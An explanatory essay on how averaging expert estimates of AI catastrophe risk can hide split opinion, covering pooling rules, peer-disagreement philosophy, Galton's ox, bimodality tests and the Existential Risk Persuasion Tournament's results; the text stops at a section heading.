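# How averaging can hide disagreement in estimates of AI risk

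## How many judgements become one number

Nobody can measure the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, so companies, governments and journalists rely on the judgement of people who have studied the question. These people disagree, often widely. Those who use their answers usually combine them into an *aggregate*, a single figure or verdict such as an average, a middle value or the result of a vote. The choice between these matters most when the answers come from opposing camps.

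Ten assessors might each estimate the probability of the same AI catastrophe over the same period, with five saying 2% and five saying 80%. The average is 41%, which is 39 percentage points away from every assessor's estimate. If their employer has promised to act when the risk is above 10%, and asks them to vote on whether it is, they will split five to five and an eleventh person will have to decide. Someone who hears only "41%" or "the panel found the risk to be above 10%" can't tell that half the panel put the risk at 2% and the other half at 80%.

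### The basic terms

A *probability* expresses how likely a person thinks an event is, from 0 to 1 or from 0% to 100%. The *odds* are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 80% gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, and a probability of 2% gives odds of 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. Odds are useful near the ends of the scale, where percentages make large differences look small. Lowering an estimate from 2% to 1% roughly halves the odds, while lowering it from 51% to 50% hardly changes them.

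The *mean* is the sum of the estimates divided by their number, here 410/10 = 41%. The *median* is the middle estimate when they are sorted by size or, if there is an even number of them, by convention the midpoint between the two middle ones. Here those are 2% and 80%, so the median is also 41%. A *majority vote* counts how many estimates fall on each side of a fixed threshold, so an assessor at 11% and an assessor at 80% cast the same vote on the 10% question.

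An eleventh assessor affects the three methods very differently:

| Eleventh answer | Mean | Median | Vote on "above 10%?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 41% | 41% | tied, 5 to 5 |
| 2% | 37% | 2% | no, 6 to 5 |
| 80% | 45% | 80% | yes, 6 to 5 |

Opinion is *skewed* when most answers bunch together and a few trail off to one side. If the answers are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 15 and 40%, the median is 3% and the mean is 8%, because the few high answers pull the mean up. Opinion is *split* when answers form two or more separate groups with few in between. People who know a little statistics often compare the mean with the median as a check. This works for skewed opinion but fails in the example of the ten assessors, where opinion is split and both figures are 41%.

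A *false middle value* is an aggregate that lies where few or no respondents stand but is read as a moderate view they share. The 41% figure is therefore a false middle value only when it is read that way. It misleads nobody when printed beside the ten answers, but on its own it suggests that the panel's members are moderately worried, when none of them are.

### Two readings of an average

The sentence "the group believes 41%" is false of the ten assessors. A different sentence is easily confused with it: "an outsider who trusts each camp equally should believe 41%". This one may well be true. Suppose the outsider gives a 50% chance that the low camp has judged the evidence correctly, and a 50% chance that the high camp has. The outsider's own probability of catastrophe is then

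0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 80% = 41%.

The outsider is undecided between two accounts, one in which the world is fairly safe and one in which it is very dangerous. A convincing refutation of either camp would move the outsider's estimate most of the way to the other camp's figure, which is 2% for the safe account and 80% for the dangerous one.

In *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement*, French, Hanea and colleagues (2021) distinguish an "expert problem", in which a decision-maker outside the group wants to learn from its members, from a "group decision problem", in which the members are responsible for the decision. An outside decision-maker may give more weight to the better judges, but members of a group that decides for itself can claim an equal say even when colleagues think them poor judges. French and colleagues add a "textbook problem", in which experts supply judgements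 for other people to use in circumstances not yet defined, and note that little has been written about it. A published survey of opinion on AI risk is an example of this third problem, because the people who compute the average do not know who will use it or for what.

An aggregate can also simply describe what experts think. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*, write that a combined distribution can "ideally" represent a summary of current expert opinion. A mean is a fair summary when ten assessors all say 38%, 40% or 44%, but a poor one when five are at each extreme, even if an outsider finds it useful.

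An example from philosophy shows what the outsider should and should not average. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) retell David Christensen's story of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each, the other $45, and neither has any reason to think the other is worse at arithmetic. Christensen advises them to give equal credence to $43 and $45, not to pay $44 each, which neither calculation supports. Adam Elga defends the general principle as the "equal weight view". If you thought beforehand that you and a friend were equally likely to judge a claim correctly, and you then find that you disagree, you should think it 50% likely that you are right. For the ten assessors, this means trusting the two camps equally, which gives a probability of 41% but does not make a world of medium danger any more likely.

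In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes being in roughly the outsider's position. He joined the advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had thought much less about AI than about climate change, and he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him. Gowers also shows why such a person wants a number, since working out the expected benefit of reducing the risk requires a probability. He estimates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

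Philosophers disagree about how far equal trust is justified. Elkin and Pettigrew set out several objections. Thomas Kelly holds that the right response depends on all the evidence, including both the original evidence about the claim and the fact that somebody disagrees. Jennifer Lackey imagines a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, and points out that the sensible conclusion is that something is wrong with the colleague. An outsider who has read both camps' arguments and found a plain mistake in one of them need not stay at 41%.

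Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that one can justify averaging probabilities on procedural grounds, as a fair representation of what people think, but not on epistemic grounds, as a way of getting at the truth, because the average may not reflect the information behind the opinions. French and colleagues say that fairness has no place in the expert problem. Taken together, these positions mean that the outsider cannot justify the 41% by saying that every assessor deserves an equal say. The outsider needs either a reason to think the camps equally reliable or evidence that averages tend to be accurate, and there is a good deal of such evidence.

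### Where these figures appear

Aggregates of opinion on AI risk appear in three main places. One is surveys, in which researchers put the same questions to many people and publish a mean, a median or a percentage. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. "More than half" would be true whether 51% or 95% of them held that view.

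Estimates also come from collections of public statements, usually lists of well-known people with a percentage beside each name. The percentage is the person's *p(doom)*, the probability they give that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Both the catastrophe and the time span vary from speaker to speaker. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The day after the warning, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported growing interest in p(doom). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. However, Shendruk restated Hubinger's claim with a date of 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. Since the time span can change within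 a single article, a list compiled from years of interviews probably doesn't keep it consistent.

Finally, AI companies combine judgements when they decide whether a new model has reached a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Test results seldom settle the question, so people have to judge, and somebody has to turn their judgements into a yes or a no. A tie is a practical problem here, and it raises the question of the *pivotal vote*, one that would change the result if it were cast the other way. The chance of casting a pivotal vote depends on how evenly the others divide.

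### Two bodies of theory

Social choice theory studies how to combine several people's votes, preferences or judgements into one collective result. Theorists usually set out conditions that a reasonable rule should meet, then work out which rules, if any, meet them all. Dietrich and List give an example for probabilities with two conditions. The group's probability for an event must depend only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the group must adopt any set of opinions that all its members share. When there are more than two possible states of the world, only weighted or unweighted means satisfy both conditions. Neither condition excludes a false middle value, because the first allows a figure like 41% and the second doesn't apply when members disagree. The part of the theory that bears on capability thresholds is judgement aggregation, which covers yes-or-no opinions.

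Research on forecast aggregation is more empirical. Researchers combine forecasts in various ways and measure the errors once the outcome is known. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports that, over more than fifty years of this work, simple methods such as the plain average have proved hard to beat. This is partly because equal weights don't have to be estimated, while weights fitted to past performance add errors of their own, and partly because individual biases often cancel out. This is strong evidence for averaging, but it comes from forecasts that could later be checked, and nobody will be able to check forecasts of human extinction in the same way. The mean is also only one *pooling rule*, or formula for turning several probabilities into one, and different rules can give very different results when opinion is split.

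### Galton and the ox

In *Vox Populi* (1907), the statistician Francis Galton considered which single figure should represent a crowd's guesses. He used the entry cards from a competition at a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed the dressed weight of an ox. Galton chose the median of the 787 legible guesses because, he argued, a majority of the voters would consider any other figure too low or too high. He reported a median of 1,207 pounds, against a true weight of 1,198.

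Karl Pearson recounts in his biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, that Galton was thinking of juries setting damages and committees deciding on a sum of money. Galton distrusted the mean for such purposes because it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", a phrase Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*.

Hooker replied in the journal *Nature* that the mean, which he estimated at 1,196 pounds, was much closer to the true weight than the median. Galton (1907) answered a week later that the mean was 1,197, and declined to argue over which measure was better in general. Hooker wanted the figure nearest the truth, as an outsider would, while Galton was writing about voting and wanted the figure a crowd could be said to have chosen. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, later went through Galton's worksheets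 and found errors in the published numbers. The correct median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197, so the mean had been exactly right.

Popular accounts mostly report the mean. James Surowiecki opened *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with the story. When critics complained that Galton had favoured the median, Surowiecki replied in a comment on the blog post *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* that Galton's preference was irrelevant to the book's argument.

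Galton's reasoning suits the ox, because the guesses clustered closely around the middle one, but it works poorly for the ten assessors. Five of them would call 41% too high and five would call it too low. Neither group is a majority, yet all ten reject the figure, and the same is true of every other figure between 2% and 80%. Galton also recommended the median for its stability, since removing one answer moves it by at most half a place in the ranking, whereas in a small group it may change the mean a great deal. Among the guesses at Plymouth, half a place was about a pound. If one of the assessors at 80% withdraws, the mean falls from 41% to 37%, while the median falls from 41% to 2%.

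## When the average is the right answer and when it misleads

Hooker and Galton calculated different figures from the same guesses for different purposes. Anyone who produces or judges an aggregate estimate of AI risk should likewise first ask what it is for. The ten assessors' mean of 41% is what an outsider needs for one kind of decision, but it leads to serious mistakes in others.

### A single choice, made now

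Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and full protection against it costs 30. An outsider who thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right must make a final decision today about whether to buy protection. By the *law of total probability*, this outsider's probability of a catastrophe is 41%. Without protection, the *expected loss* (the loss multiplied by its probability) is therefore 41 units. This is more than the 30 units that protection costs, so the outsider should buy it.

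If all ten members of a second panel said 41%, because they agreed that the outcome depends on chance events nobody can foresee, the expected loss would again be 41 and the outsider should again pay. Whatever the loss and the price, the choice depends only on the average probability. This is because expected loss is proportional to probability, so the average of the two camps' expected losses (2 and 80 here) always equals the expected loss at the average probability. Other pooling rules lack this property. The geometric mean of odds gives 22% here, and an outsider who relied on it would save the 30 but take on an expected loss of 41.

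Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, defend the same reasoning with two urns. In one, 40% of the marbles are red, and in the other, 80% are. You win a prize if you draw a red marble from an urn you can't identify. If you believe you are equally likely to have either urn, your chance of winning is 60%. A lower figure would give extra weight to the 40% urn, which contradicts that belief. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that a range of probabilities always implies a single one, even if nobody states it.

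Many people resist this. The economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that most would rather bet on an urn with exactly 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mixture. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this preference as a mistake. Someone who pays extra to bet on red from the known urn must think red is less than 50% likely in the unknown one. But the same person will also pay extra to bet on black, and the two colors can't both be less than 50% likely. They argue that people should express caution in how they value outcomes. A government that especially fears a catastrophe can value the loss at 1,000 instead of 100, but it has no reason to raise its probability from 41% to 60%.

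Their argument applies only to probabilities. They think it would be wrong to reduce the possible sizes of a foreign nuclear arsenal to one figure, because a planner needs to consider the possibilities separately. Similarly, if half a panel expects some AI capability to arrive in 2030 and the other half expects it in 2060, a planner should not simply prepare for 2045.

### The search for Osama bin Laden

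Friedman and Zeckhauser had in mind a real decision from spring 2011, when American officials were debating whether Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to the journalist Mark Bowden, whose account they follow, the leader of the CIA team on the case put the probability as high as 95%. Michael Morell, a senior intelligence official, said 60%. Most people put it at about 80%, and some as low as 40% or even 30%. President Obama complained that he was hearing "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on 50/50.

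Friedman and Zeckhauser thought the average was perfectly usable. If the estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% seem equally plausible, their mean is 69%, well above Obama's figure. He had in effect given extra weight to the low estimates, which were the hardest to defend because the lowest came from a "Red Team" whose job was to argue against the evidence. Without that estimate, the mean is 78%. In an interview published by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that the clearest advice would have been a weighted average and a separate statement of how confident people were.

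Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to choose the weights, since a president often doesn't know the evidence or the people well enough. They concede that averaging gives analysts a motive to exaggerate, and suggest that the team leader's 95% may have been an attempt to push Obama to act. They reply that no procedure removes this motive, and that colleagues who notice an exaggeration can discount the estimate.

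The case was easier than AI risk in two respects. Friedman and Zeckhauser assume the officials had the same evidence, and Morell said they did. Opinion was also skewed rather than split, with most people near 80% and a few lower, so a mean of 69% or 78% was not far from what many of them thought, unlike the ten assessors' mean of 41%.

### Finding out before acting

The split starts to matter when the outsider can investigate first. Suppose that research could establish which camp is right before the danger arrives. There is an even chance that the low camp is right, in which case the outsider saves the 30 and accepts an expected loss of 2. If the high camp is right, the outsider pays 30 for protection. The average cost is

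0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 16.

Acting at once costs 30, so learning the answer is worth up to 14. If all ten assessors had agreed on an irreducible 41%, there would be nothing to find out, so the research would be worth nothing. The mean is the same in both cases, so someone who knows only the mean can't tell whether to fund the research.

Real research would be less conclusive. A study that identifies the right camp nine times in ten is worth about 10, and one that does so seven times in ten is worth about 2. A study that is right less than about 64% of the time is worthless, because even after a reassuring result the outsider would still put the risk above 30% and buy protection. If protection were priced at 1, both camps would recommend buying it, and at 90 neither would, so learning who was right would not help the outsider. Research into the disagreement is valuable only when the camps' estimates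 lie on opposite sides of the break-even probability, which is 30% in this example.

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose a way of reporting this. Beside the probability, analysts should state its *responsiveness*, meaning how far it might move within a given time as new information comes in. They illustrate the idea with three hypothetical reports to Obama, all of which put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70%:

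- Analysts have exhausted their sources, and in a month their estimate is equally likely to be 60%, 70% or 80%.
- There is a 75% chance that the estimate will rise to 80%, a 20% chance that it will fall to 50%, and a 5% chance that analysts will learn he is not there.
- There is a 35% chance that analysts will learn he is there, a 15% chance that they will learn he is not, and a 50% chance that nothing will change.

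In every case the possible future estimates must average 70%, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should raise it now. But a president has much more reason to wait after the last report than after the first. A comparable report on the ten assessors would be "41% now, and either 2% or 80% once we know which camp is right". It should also cover whether anyone could realistically find out. If no research could settle the matter in time, the outsider again has only one choice to make, and the mean is enough.

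### Risks that return every year

Averaging too early causes a different error when a risk recurs. Suppose that half the panel puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year and the other half at 20% a year. The mean is about 10% a year, which over ten years gives a 35% chance of survival. The low camp's own figure, however, implies a 99% chance of surviving the decade and the high camp's an 11% chance, and the average of those is 55%. The gap widens with time:

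| Years | Low camp's chance of survival | High camp's chance of survival | Average of the two | Chance at the averaged yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 11% | 55% | 35% |
| 30 | 97% | 0.1% | 49% | 4% |

An outsider who trusts the camps equally should put the chance of a safe decade at 55%. The 35% figure is wrong because it assumes the yearly risk stays at 10% no matter how many safe years have passed. Each safe year is evidence for the low camp. After ten of them, the outsider should be 90% confident that the low camp is right, up from 50%, and should estimate the yearly risk at 2%, down from 10%.

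The outsider can avoid the error by doing the whole calculation separately with each camp's figure and then averaging the results. The same applies to arguments with several premises, where multiplying the average estimates for each premise can give a different result from averaging the assessors' own conclusions.

### Describing what a profession believes

Some aggregates are meant only to report expert opinion, not to inform a particular decision. In *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, Elkin (2021) imagines two equally competent medical experts who put the probability that a treatment works at 30% and 90%. The mean of 60% hides how far apart they are and suggests that both lean towards the treatment, when one of them thinks it probably won't work. Elkin is answering the philosopher Martin Peterson, who objects to combining experts' probabilities at all because the result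 may look "much more precise than it actually is". The 41% is open to the same complaints.

Climate researchers had the same debate in the 1990s. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued against combining when experts disagree because they hold different theories of how the climate works. The share of experts who accept a theory is not the probability that the theory is true. Keith proposed running the analysis separately with each expert's judgements. There is no need to combine the judgements if they all lead to the same policy, and policymakers should know if they don't.

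In the protection example, the decision can depend on who sits on the panel. With six assessors at 2% and four at 80%, the mean is 33% and the outsider should pay for protection. With seven and three, the mean is 25% and the outsider should not. Replacing one assessor reverses the decision, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. This is a serious objection to using headcount to measure how likely each camp is to be right, but less of an objection to averaging with weights the outsider has chosen for a reason. An outsider who has to act can't avoid weights, since paying 30 only makes sense for someone who gives the high camp at least a 36% chance of being right.

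### Whether the assessors themselves should move

The members of the panel face a different question from the outsider's, which is whether an assessor at 2% should change their estimate on learning that a colleague says 80%. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) gives the main argument for the equal weight view, which applies to disagreements with an *epistemic peer*, someone you thought was as likely as you to be mistaken if the two of you disagreed. Suppose that you and a peer watch a horse race and see different winners. If you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right, you could be 70% confident after every later disagreement. After a long series of races, you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, without having checked any results. Elga finds this absurd, and so rejects giving your own judgement any extra weight.

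Elga answers the objection that the equal weight view seems to demand that we give up most of our convictions, since clever, informed people disagree about nearly everything interesting. In his example, two friends, Ann and Beth, are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of it. Ann therefore expected Beth to be wrong about abortion too, so Beth is not a peer in Elga's sense, and Ann need not give her opinion equal weight.

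Critics reply that Ann should not assume she is right about the related questions, and should consider all the disagreements together. Elga answers that if Ann sets aside her views on all of them, too few of her views remain for her to have any opinion of Beth's judgement. The equal weight view then does not determine how she should respond to the disagreement.

The camps at 2% and 80% may well be in Ann and Beth's position. They probably also disagree about how fast AI will improve and how easily developers can control it, and each will see the other's answers as further mistakes. If so, Elga's argument does not require either camp to move to 41%, and its members can reasonably stay where they are. The argument also does not show that the outsider should trust the camps equally. Elga does not give a general account of how much to trust an adviser, and he adds that the equal weight view does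 not in general call for simple averaging.

Others reject the equal weight view altogether. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that it lets unreasonable beliefs become reasonable merely because people hold them. If two people have both misjudged the evidence, it is still rational on this view to split the difference between them. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, notes that philosophers disagree about the equal weight view itself, so anyone who accepts it should become less confident in it.

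### When agreement should raise confidence

A mean can never be higher than the highest estimate or lower than the lowest. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue that this is sometimes a defect. They borrow an example from David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident of having calculated the right dose for a patient. A colleague works it out independently and is 96% confident of the same dose. The mean is 96.5%, slightly lower than the doctor's original figure, yet the second calculation ought to make the doctor more confident. Easwaran and colleagues call such an effect "synergy", and propose a rule that allows for it. If two people give probabilities *p* and *q*, the new probability is

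*pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)),

which amounts to multiplying their odds. Two spectators who are each 80% confident that Horse A won have odds of 4 to 1. The product is 16 to 1, or 94%.

In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler reject the doctor's extra confidence. They say it would be absurd for the doctor to become less worried about a mistake after hearing from a colleague who is slightly more worried. They hold that a resolved estimate should always lie within the range of the peers' estimates. This is plausible if the doctors share all their evidence and reasoning. But the doctors did separate calculations, and a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other, so Christensen seems to be right about this case.

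The multiplying rule, in its basic form, suits people whose evidence is completely independent. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so the rule can give extreme results when applied to their estimates. Combining one estimate of 2% with one of 80% would give 7.5%. Combining five of each would give less than 1 in 250,000, far below even the lower estimate, because the rule treats every answer below 50% as new evidence against a catastrophe.

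A shared starting point can also mislead in the opposite direction. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start by thinking that a state has a 5% chance of attacking its neighbour. One discovers secret arms imports and goes up to 30%, while the other discovers large, unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40%. If they shared what they knew, both should end up higher. If the discoveries are independent evidence, the combined probability is 84%, whereas the mean is 35% and simply multiplying the analysts' odds gives 22%. Easwaran and colleagues present their rule as a rough guide and offer a modified version for people who share background knowledge. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes use the rule to resolve disagreements between experts.

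An outsider should therefore average when the camps hold rival accounts of which only one can be right, and use the multiplying rule when each assessor holds a separate piece of evidence, because averaging would waste most of that evidence. A table of survey answers rarely shows which case is closer to the truth, so researchers have to ask respondents for their reasons to find out.

### Keeping more than one probability

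Another option is to keep several probabilities instead of reducing the estimates to one. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1974 that a rational person's opinion may be a set of probabilities. Elkin applies this idea to expert disagreement and says that a decision-maker whose experts give 30% and 90% should adopt both figures. For the ten assessors, the set would be 2% and 80%.

Elkin and Wheeler's main argument for sets of probabilities is that averaging can erase a point on which everyone agrees. In their example, one meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain tomorrow and a 20% chance that a biased coin will land heads today. Another gives 55% for rain and 60% for heads. Both are sure that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. Yet if they average their probabilities for every combination of coin and weather, the result implies a 51% chance of rain after heads and a 45% chance after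 tails. They should then be willing to pay to see the coin before forecasting rain, which Elkin and Wheeler call "clearly absurd".

It would be absurd for either meteorologist to revise a rain forecast because of a coin toss, but an outsider might have a reason to. Heads is evidence that the second meteorologist, who thinks rain more likely, is the better judge. The outsider's estimate therefore rises, for the same reason that a safe year should change an estimate of a yearly risk. This is justified only if people who are right about coins tend to be right about rain, which seems doubtful. In the AI debate, a camp's being right about the next few years is probably some evidence that it will be right about later ones.

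Sets of probabilities are less helpful when somebody has to decide. Under Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, an option is acceptable if it is best under at least one probability in the set. At 2% the outsider should go without protection, and at 80% the outsider should buy it, so the rule allows both. The outsider could prepare for the worst figure in the set, but that means ignoring the low camp. Friedman and Zeckhauser would say that any choice implies a probability anyway. Elkin himself acknowledges in *Imprecise probability in epistemology* (2017) that the approach has shortcomings for learning from experience.

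These difficulties matter little when the purpose is to describe opinion, because a description doesn't have to choose between options. The wording of the set does matter. Levi's original version includes every average of the opinions in it, which brings back 41%, while Elkin's contains only the experts' own figures. Writing "five said 2% and five said 80%" avoids the impression a reader might get from "between 2% and 80%" that most of the assessors were somewhere in the middle.

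## Checking whether opinion is split, and showing it

When ten people give only two different answers, an analyst can easily report that five said 2% and five said 80%. With a hundred answers scattered between 0% and 99%, the analyst first has to check whether there are separate camps. The analyst can make a mistake by averaging over a split, or by reporting two camps when there is only one widely spread group.

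### Plotting the answers on two scales

The first plot should show every answer on the ordinary probability scale, from 0% to 100%. On this plot, answers of 1% and one in a million appear at almost the same spot.

The second plot should use *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.4, 2% has −3.9 and one in a million has −13.8. Moving a given distance along this scale always multiplies the odds by the same amount, so small probabilities spread out. They may spread out too much for some purposes. One in a billion is as far from one in a million as one in a million is from 0.1%, yet all three would lead the outsider in the protection example to the same decision. An analyst needs both plots because two groups may be visible on only one of them.

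An answer of exactly 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so it can't be shown on the second plot. The respondent may think the event is impossible, or may have rounded down. Some analysts replace zeros with a tiny number, but then the average log-odds depend on the number they choose. With one zero among ten answers, entering one in a million instead of one in a billion doubles the pooled odds. Printing the number of zeros beside the plot is safer.

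People also prefer round numbers, so answers cluster at 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, and these clusters can look like groups with different views. Some people who answer 50% mean only that they have no idea.

Comparing the mean with the median can miss a split in opinion, because the two are sometimes equal even when opinion is split. A more direct check for a false middle value is to count how many answers lie near the figure someone plans to publish.

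### Three measures and what they miss

The *variance* of a set of answers is the average squared distance from the mean. If the respondents fall into groups of equal size, it divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within the groups + variance of the group means.

Suppose that the low camp says 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3% and the high camp says 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90%. The variance within the groups is about 25 and the variance between them is 1,521, so 98% of the disagreement lies between the camps. (With unequal groups, the larger ones get more weight.)

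Measuring how much of the variance lies between groups can reveal a split only if the groups are defined by something other than the answers, such as the respondents' profession. If the answers are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, dividing them at 50% puts 75% of the variance between the two halves, even though opinion isn't split into camps.

The *dip test*, which the statisticians John and Pamela Hartigan published in 1985, doesn't require dividing the answers into groups. It starts from the cumulative curve, which gives the share of answers at or below each value. If the answers have a single peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the curve of this shape that best fits the answers and measures the largest vertical gap between it and the actual curve. That gap, the *dip*, is never more than 0.25. The analyst compares it with the dips of random samples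 from a flat distribution. With ten answers, about one such sample in twenty has a dip above roughly 0.13.

The *bimodality coefficient* is quicker to calculate:

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis.

The bimodality coefficient is calculated from skewness, which measures how lopsided the answers are, and kurtosis, which measures how much the most distant answers contribute to the spread. Its maximum is 1. A flat distribution scores 5/9, or about 0.56, and analysts often take a higher score as a sign of two groups.

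| Ten answers | Mean | Median | Dip | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five at 2%, five at 80% | 41% | 41% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| five at 5%, five at 10% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| nine at 2%, one at 80% | 9.8% | 2% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 15, 40% | 8% | 3% | 0.10 | 0.89 |

The dip test finds the split among the ten assessors, but it gives the same result for five people at 5% and five at 10%, because it doesn't measure how far apart the groups are. It also misses small groups. Eight answers at 2% and two at 80% have a dip of only 0.10, which is unremarkable for a sample of ten. The test also cannot separate groups that overlap heavily. Two equally large, bell-shaped groups with the same spread form a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). In large samples,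 clusters of answers at round numbers can produce a significant dip by themselves.

The bimodality coefficient has a worse defect. The answers in the last row of the table are merely skewed, yet they score 0.89. Any set with only two distinct answers scores 1, even if nine people agree and one does not. A high score is therefore a reason to look at the plot again, but it is not evidence of two camps. With either measure, a small sample that shows no split is weak evidence of agreement.

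### Seeing two camps that are not there

The essay *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)* argues from a survey with a "strong bi-modal distribution" that people must be using fundamentally different methods to estimate p(doom). It claims that if they disagreed only about details, their answers would follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

However, a bell curve on the log-odds scale can look like two camps on the probability scale. A commenter made this point about a forum poll on AI doom, in which the lowest and highest of the four answer ranges drew the most votes. On the log-odds scale, those two ranges have no outer limit, while the middle ones are narrow. The commenter found the results consistent with one bell curve, centred on −2.5 (about 8%) with a standard deviation of about 5.

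The effect is easy to reproduce. If people's log-odds follow that curve and a poll offers the ranges below 1%, 1–10%, 10–50% and above 50%, the four options will get about 34%, 19%, 17% and 31% of the votes. This looks like two camps with few people between them, even though the most common log-odds are those around 8%. The option "below 1%" includes everyone from just under 1% to one in a billion and lower. The option "1–10%" covers only 2.4 units of log-odds, less than half a standard deviation.

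Dividing the probability scale into equal ranges doesn't help. With ten ranges of ten percentage points each, 52% of the answers would fall in the lowest range, 17% in the highest, and about 3% in each range between 30% and 70%.

Two tall bars at the ends of a poll don't establish whether respondents fall into two groups, because four totals are too few to tell. An analyst needs the individual answers. Even when those answers form a single bell curve, the disagreement can be large. With a standard deviation of 5 in log-odds, the middle two-thirds of respondents range from 0.06% to 92%. The mean of their probabilities is about 32%, but only 3% of them give an answer between 30% and 40%. Few respondents may therefore hold a view near the mean, even when they don't form separate groups.

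### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to make people with opposing views of AI risk argue it out is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. (The institute's summary of the AI results, which it wrote with Rose Hadshar, swaps these two numbers, but it also lists 88 superforecasters as answering the AI questions.)

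Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and wrote out their reasons with a team. The institute gave prizes for good written reasons. Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, it also rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method it calls *reciprocal scoring*.

These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
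|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Other figures from the tournament are easy to mistake for these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but these are for human extinction by 2100 from all causes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the tournament's forecasters put extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That is the median for 29 AI experts, and the median for 88 superforecasters was an eighth as high. A single median for everyone would fall between the two, and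 its exact value would depend on how many of each group the institute had recruited.

The individual answers don't fit well into two camps, even though the medians of superforecasters and AI experts for extinction from AI by 2100 differ by a factor of eight. Among all the experts and superforecasters, leaving out seven people who answered exactly 0, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, nearly 400,000 times as high. If the logarithms of the answers roughly follow a bell curve, only about 5% of their variance lies between superforecasters and AI experts, and the rest is disagreement within each group.

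About half the superforecasters' answers clump next to zero on a probability scale, but spread over many orders of magnitude on a logarithmic one. Most of the AI experts' answers are scattered fairly evenly between 0.1% and near certainty. The tournament answers therefore look more like those of one very broad group than like those of the ten assessors. The raw answers are public, so anyone can run the dip test on them.

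Wording may account for some of the spread. In a survey of the public for the same project, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. Nobody had tested whether the effect was smaller among the tournament's participants, but an employee of the institute expected it to be, because most experts already had well-considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

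### Four months of argument

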